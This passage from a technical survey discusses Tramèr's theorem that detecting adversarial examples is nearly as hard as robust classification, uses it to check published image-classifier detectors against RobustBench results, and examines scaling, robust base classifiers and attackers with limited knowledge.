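*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to expect these failures to continue even with better detector designs. It treats the classifier and its detector as a single classifier f that either returns a class or rejects the input.

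Call f reliable on a clean input x at budget ε if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts x and labels it correctly.
- For every input within distance ε of x, it either returns the correct label or rejects.

The robust error of f is the share of clean inputs on which f is not reliable. A rejected clean input counts as an error, so f can't get a low robust error by rejecting everything. For a classifier without a reject option, the robust error is 1 minus its robust accuracy.

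**Theorem.** If a classifier with a reject option has robust error α at budget ε, then some classifier without a reject option has robust error at most α at budget ε/2.

The new classifier, g, uses f as a component. Given an input x̂, which may be adversarial, it works as follows:

1. If f accepts x̂, return f's label.
2. If f rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and return f's label for that input.
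3. If f accepts none of them, return a random label.

**Proof.** Take a clean input x with true label y on which f is reliable at ε, and let x̂ be any input within ε/2 of x. If f accepts x̂, its label is y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If f rejects x̂, the search will succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input x′, but by the triangle inequality

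d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so f's label for x′ is also y. Thus g is correct on every input within ε/2 of x. It can fail only near clean inputs on which f is not reliable, and these make up a share α. ∎

For example, suppose inputs are points on a number line, and f accepts values from −1 to 1 as class A and values from 9 to 11 as class B, and rejects everything else. For the clean input 0, f is reliable at a budget of 8. An attacker with half that budget moves the input to 4, which f rejects. The new classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted values only between 0 and 1, and correctly returns A. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

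#### The cost of the search

Searching a short stretch of a line is easy, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the set of images a deep network accepts can be irregular. No known method is guaranteed to find an accepted image in reasonable time. So anyone with f can define g, but running g may be infeasible. A practical, reliable detector could therefore exist without an equally practical robust classifier.

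Tramèr doubts that this gap is large. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, and the difficulty is doing the same on new images. Nobody has yet found a way to make classifiers much more robust by using extra computation at inference. This argument rests on experience, and the theorem doesn't rule out an exception.

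Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is reliable at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. This detector also requires a search, and it rejects clean inputs close to a boundary, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

#### A plausibility check for published detectors

The theorem turns any claim about a detector into a claim about a classifier, which researchers can compare with well-tested results. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. The sum of a detector's false alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's clean error is an upper limit on the robust error that the published figures imply. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was more robust than the best one known at the time. The table gives five examples that appeared earlier.

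| Detector | Dataset and budget ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε/2 | Best known at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Digits, Euclidean 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, 20 on the 0–255 scale | at least 81% | 59% |
| Kernel density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10, Euclidean 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, Euclidean 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
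| Roth and colleagues' noise test | CIFAR-10, 8 on the 0–255 scale | at least 66% | 79% |

Tramèr treats the original results as worst cases, although most of the original tests used only static attacks. The measurements may be accurate for those attacks, but they can't be worst-case figures unless the detectors also contain an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification. A weak detector can still pass this check if its claimed robustness is too modest to imply such a breakthrough. The check needs error rates at a specific threshold, so it can't be applied to layer regression's AUROC of 0.80.

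This argument can be applied to the later results of Lapid and colleagues, who retrained their six detectors on detector-aware attacks with a budget of 16. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from near zero in most cases to between 0.94 and 1.00. With ResNet-50, the attacks' success rate rounded to zero at a false alarm rate of 5%. Adding that 5% to the classifier's clean error of 6.6%, the implied classifier would have a robust accuracy of about 88% at a budget of 8. The highest figure in RobustBench, a public ranking based on one strong set of attacks, was 75.28% when Bunzel (2026) examined it in July 2026 for *VanillaBench*.

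The results at other budgets suggest that the attacks missed some perturbations that would have succeeded. Detection generally improved as the budget grew, which can't be true of the worst case, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use any of the smaller changes. Yet attack success rates reached 17% at some smaller budgets, and none was above 6% at a budget of 16. The detectors had probably learned to recognise perturbations of the size they trained on, as the detector of Metzen and colleagues had.

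Certified defences avoid this problem because they come with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed. Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 classifier with a certified detector. The classifier's robust accuracy was 39% at a budget of 4 and 33% at 8. The detector had similar robust accuracy at twice those budgets, with 37% at 8 and 32% at 16. The reject option thus roughly doubled the budget that the defence could withstand, as the theorem predicts, with no further gain. The close match is only supporting evidence, since an unlimited search could certify more inputs than these methods do.

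### What clean accuracy leaves out

A detector that stays reliable at ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust at ε/2, at least by someone who could carry out the search this requires. Clean accuracy alone does not make a classifier robust. The CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, has 89% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. There is therefore no reason to expect clean accuracy alone to produce a reliable detector.

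The results of Roth and colleagues fit this explanation. Across their three classifiers, as clean accuracy rose, both accuracy under the static attack and detection of the detector-aware attack fell. However, three classifiers are too few to establish a rule.

On some tasks, improving clean accuracy beyond a certain point may even make reliable detection impossible. Tramèr cites an earlier proof that, for certain classification problems, every classifier with a low enough clean error must have a high robust error. By the theorem, the same is true of classifiers with a reject option at twice the budget (not half, as printed in the paper).

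### Does robust accuracy rise with size?

Larger classifiers could still help because they have higher robust accuracy, but the effect of size alone is small. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), trained vision transformers on adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 images and of 50 million similar images from a generative model. Their largest network reached a robust accuracy of 74.97% at a budget of 8, compared with the previous best of 71.07%. The table separates the effect of size from the effect of longer training.

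| Network | Training epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier best, a wide residual network | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Base transformer | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Base transformer | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Large transformer | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Large transformer | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

With equal training, the large transformer, which is deeper and wider, beat the base one by 0.9 points. Training the base transformer three times as long improved its score by 1.2 points. The base transformer also matched the previous best network with about a third as many parameters.

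The training data mattered far more than either. A base transformer trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images had a robust accuracy of 56.9% against a 40-step gradient attack. When 90% of the training images were generated, its robust accuracy was 73.8%.

Clean and robust accuracy rise together in the table, so among classifiers with this kind of training, the more accurate one is often also more robust. The inheritance argument is most likely to hold against an informed attacker in this setting, but none of these experiments included a detector.

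Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far such growth could go. They trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. To the results they fitted a formula which, for generated images of perfect quality, is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

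N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow, and E is the loss that remains no matter how large they get. The fit implies that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises slowly and levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading chips.

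In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because some attacks had changed these tiny pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. The retrained detectors of Lapid and colleagues imply 88%, which is even less plausible because it would be close to human performance.

Bartoldson and colleagues' best model reached 74%, and progress since then has been slow. In July 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench was a 94-layer wide residual network with 93.6% clean accuracy and the 75.28% robust accuracy mentioned above. The top ImageNet model was a transformer with 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy at a budget of only 4. The newest models in the ranking date from 2024, so it may not include later gains.

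Bunzel also compared the clean accuracy of robust and ordinary classifiers. None of the 186 robust models in the ranking matched the best ordinary classifier on the same dataset. Their clean accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 points lower than that of ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design, depending on the dataset and norm. A defender who upgrades to the most accurate classifier will therefore not get the most robust one.

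### Detectors with a robust classifier

*Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (Osakabe et al., 2022) combines an ordinary 18-layer residual network with a robust one of the same design. The two should agree on a clean image and disagree on an adversarial one, so the detector learns to recognise attacks from both sets of logits. The robust network classifies images whose pixels have been shuffled within small blocks according to a secret key, and it was not trained on adversarial inputs.

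The table compares the AUROC of this detector and the Mahalanobis detector of Lee et al. on CIFAR-10. It also shows how well each network resisted the attacks.

| Attack | Two classifiers | Mahalanobis | Ordinary network's accuracy | Robust network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.805 | 0.994 | 55.7% | 81.2% |
| PGD | 1.000 | 0.983 | 10.0% | 88.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.952 | 0.727 | 10.0% | 91.1% |
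| Saliency-map attack | 0.952 | 0.921 | 10.4% | 74.3% |

The pair of classifiers did better against three of the four attacks. Its result against the fast gradient sign method was weak because the ordinary network still labelled more than half of those images correctly, so the two networks often agreed and there was little to detect. The Mahalanobis detector can detect the perturbation even when the attack fails. The gap would probably have been smaller if the test had counted only attacks that changed the label.

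The detector also worked well on some attacks it had not trained on. After training only on Carlini and Wagner's attack, it classified 94.0% of the saliency-map test correctly, compared with 69.5% for the Mahalanobis detector. But all of these attacks were static, so the results don't show whether the robust network helps against an attacker who knows about it.

Making the base classifier robust can hurt an existing detector. For example, feature squeezing did worse on Han and colleagues' adversarially trained VGG-19 than on the normally trained one, even against static attacks. This does not necessarily make the whole system less secure, because fewer attacks succeed against a robust classifier.

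The 2026 verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far is the clearest case of robust training helping against detector-aware attacks. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's clean error was 7.0%, the false alarm rate 5.6% and the miss rate 57.2%. These add up to a robust error of at most about 70% against that attack, so the system labels correctly or rejects at least about 30% of inputs at a budget of 8. The top classifier in RobustBench, a ranking of robust classifiers, labels 75% correctly at the same budget without a detector, and its clean accuracy is about as high. It is a far larger network with far more training, so the comparison is uneven, but it suggests that a defender who has the resources for such a classifier might gain more from using it directly than from adding a verifier to an ordinary one.

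None of these experiments tested the same detector on both an ordinary and a robustly trained version of one network against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. It is therefore still unclear how much a robust base classifier helps.

### If the attacker knows less

An attacker with complete knowledge may be rare in practice, because many classifiers run on a company's server. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) describes this setting. A user sends an input and gets back a label or a refusal, but learns nothing about the computation in between. The attacker starts from an input that the server labels correctly and wins by finding an altered version that gets a wrong label, while a refusal counts as a success for the defender. A detector's score against static attacks is more informative in this setting, because many attackers can't design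 an attack around the detector's internal workings.

The usual reply comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except a secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) applies this principle, named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, to classifiers. A leaked key is easy to replace, unlike a detector's design. Most of the detectors discussed so far have no key, so under this principle the attacker knows everything about them. The two-classifier detector of Osakabe and colleagues does have a key, which is the order of the shuffled pixels. Users can also infer that a detector is present when the system refuses an input.

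An attacker without access to a classifier can still build attacks on a substitute model and send them to the real one. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) studied such attacks on systems that monitor network traffic for intrusions. Retraining these systems with a third label, "adversarial", in addition to "normal" and "attack", cut the average success rate of the attacks from 56% to 25%. Average accuracy, with each class weighted equally, also rose from 79% to 82%. The benefit depended on the attack and on which adversarial samples the training included.

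In such a setting, how much a better classifier helps depends on the share of attackers who know the detector. Suppose, in an invented example, that 10% of attackers know the detector and always get past it, that the other 90% use static attacks, and that a better classifier raises the detection of static attacks from 95% to 99%. The share of all attacks that the detector misses falls from 14.5% to 10.9%. The detector now catches most of the static attacks it used to miss, but its miss rate can't fall below 10% however good the classifier becomes. If half of the attackers know the detector, the same improvement lowers the miss rate only from 52.5% to 50.5%.
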